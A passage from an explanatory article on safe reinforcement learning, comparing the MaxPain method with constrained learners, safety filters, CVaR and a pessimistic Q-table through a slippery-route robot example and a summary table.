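In exchange, MaxPain gives up any guarantee about the total return. Q-learning finds the best policy for an agent that stays in control, and the pessimistic table finds the best one for an agent that loses control at rate k. MaxPain's combined value is generally not the value of any single policy. An engineer can compare k with a measured failure rate, but no measurement would show whether w should be 0.5 or 0.7.

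### Setting a limit on harm

A constrained Markov decision process replaces the weight with a limit. Besides its rewards, the agent receives costs, such as 1 for every collision. *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual definition:

maximise J(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

J(π) is the expected return of policy π, J_C(π) is its expected discounted total cost, and d is the limit. Many algorithms solve the problem by maximising

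J(π) − λ[J_C(π) − d]

The multiplier λ tends to rise while the cost is over the limit and to fall while it is under.

Suppose the agent slips at B on 1% of its visits, and the engineer allows one fall in 1,000 trips. The best policy takes the short route on one trip in ten, which uses up the whole allowance, and the long route otherwise. The multiplier settles at 9, the penalty at which the two routes have equal value under Q-learning. A constrained learner therefore finds the right penalty itself, and the engineer only has to set the acceptable rate of falls.

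Many of these methods learn two value functions, so they don't settle the question in favour of a single one. *A Universal Policy Wrapper With Guarantees* (2026) uses a version of PPO, a common policy-learning algorithm, with separate value functions for reward and cost. *Coordination Graphs for Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes agents that learn a Q-value for the expected discounted frequency of collisions, multiply it by λ and combine it with their reward values. This is close to MaxPain's weighted sum, but the agents' cost values predict collisions under their own behaviour, whereas MaxPain's pain values predict collisions under a policy that seeks pain.

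MaxPain sets no limit on collisions during or after training. Wang and Uchibe write that safe reinforcement learning tries to prevent failures, while their approach learns from them. In practice the difference is smaller. A learner with a multiplier can break its constraints during training even if the multiplier converges, a problem posed as an exercise in the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026). One reason is that the multiplier, λ, rises only after the cost has exceeded the limit. According to *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning by Verifying Task-Level Properties* (2023), constrained learners also have to visit unsafe states to estimate rare costs, which is how MaxPain fills its pain table too. In the robot test by Nangue Tasse and colleagues, two constrained methods with a cost limit of zero still failed fairly often.

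Preventing failures during training usually takes a separate safety filter, which checks each action and corrects it if it looks dangerous. In one experiment in *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024), a learner with a filter broke its constraints on 0.22% of training steps. Without the filter, it broke them on 82.8% of steps with no penalty for violations and on 67.0% with the penalty that reduced violations most. When the penalty was much larger, learning failed to converge. However, such filters typically need a model of how the robot moves and a definition of which states are safe, while MaxPain needs neither.

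### Judging an agent by its worst trips

Risk-sensitive methods keep a single signal but change what the agent maximises. A common choice is conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average of the worst outcomes, for example the worst 5%. With a pit worth −1 and a slip rate of 1%, the short route returns 0.9 on 99 trips out of 100 and −0.9 on the other. The worst 5% of trips average 0.54, so an agent that maximises CVaR takes the long route, which always returns 0.81. It chooses the long route whenever the slip rate is above 0.25%, while Q-learning does so only above 5%.

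Mahajan and colleagues accept that CVaR could produce similarly safe exploration without a fear system. They object that it finds the correct solution to the wrong problem, because it ignores everything except the bad outcomes, whereas a fear bias addresses the right problem but solves it incorrectly. They also doubt that CVaR is the best way to capture the bias towards withdrawal in people's reaction times. Neither objection matters much for a robot. An engineer may well want a correct solution to a problem that is defined cautiously, especially if a single bad trip could destroy the machine.

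The methods divide according to what they do when nothing can make the agent slip. In this table the pit is worth −1 unless stated otherwise:

| Method | No slips | Slips on 1% of visits |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Short | Short |
| Q-learning, pit worth −10 | Short | Long |
| Constrained, one fall per 1,000 trips | Short | Short on one trip in ten |
| CVaR, worst 5% of trips | Short | Long |
| Pessimistic table, k = 0.09 | Long | Long |
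| MaxPain, w = 0.5 | Long | Long |

The first four respond only to risks the agent has met in training, so they leave it no safety margin if it learns in a simulator with perfect grip and then drives on a wet floor. The last two give up a tenth of the return in the simulator to have that margin. This is the strongest argument for a worst-case backup, but it supports the pessimistic table as much as it supports MaxPain.

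Only a robot experiment could separate those two, and the published tests of MaxPain and its successors do not include one. Wang and Uchibe, Fujita and colleagues, and Lin and colleagues did not compare MaxPain with a constrained learner, a CVaR learner or a single pessimistic table. The pessimistic table would be the easiest to add, because it changes only one line in DQN's target. Testing it in the Turtlebot3 mazes would show how much of MaxPain's safety depends on the second network, provided k was tuned as carefully as klDMP's settings and some wheel slip was added after training.
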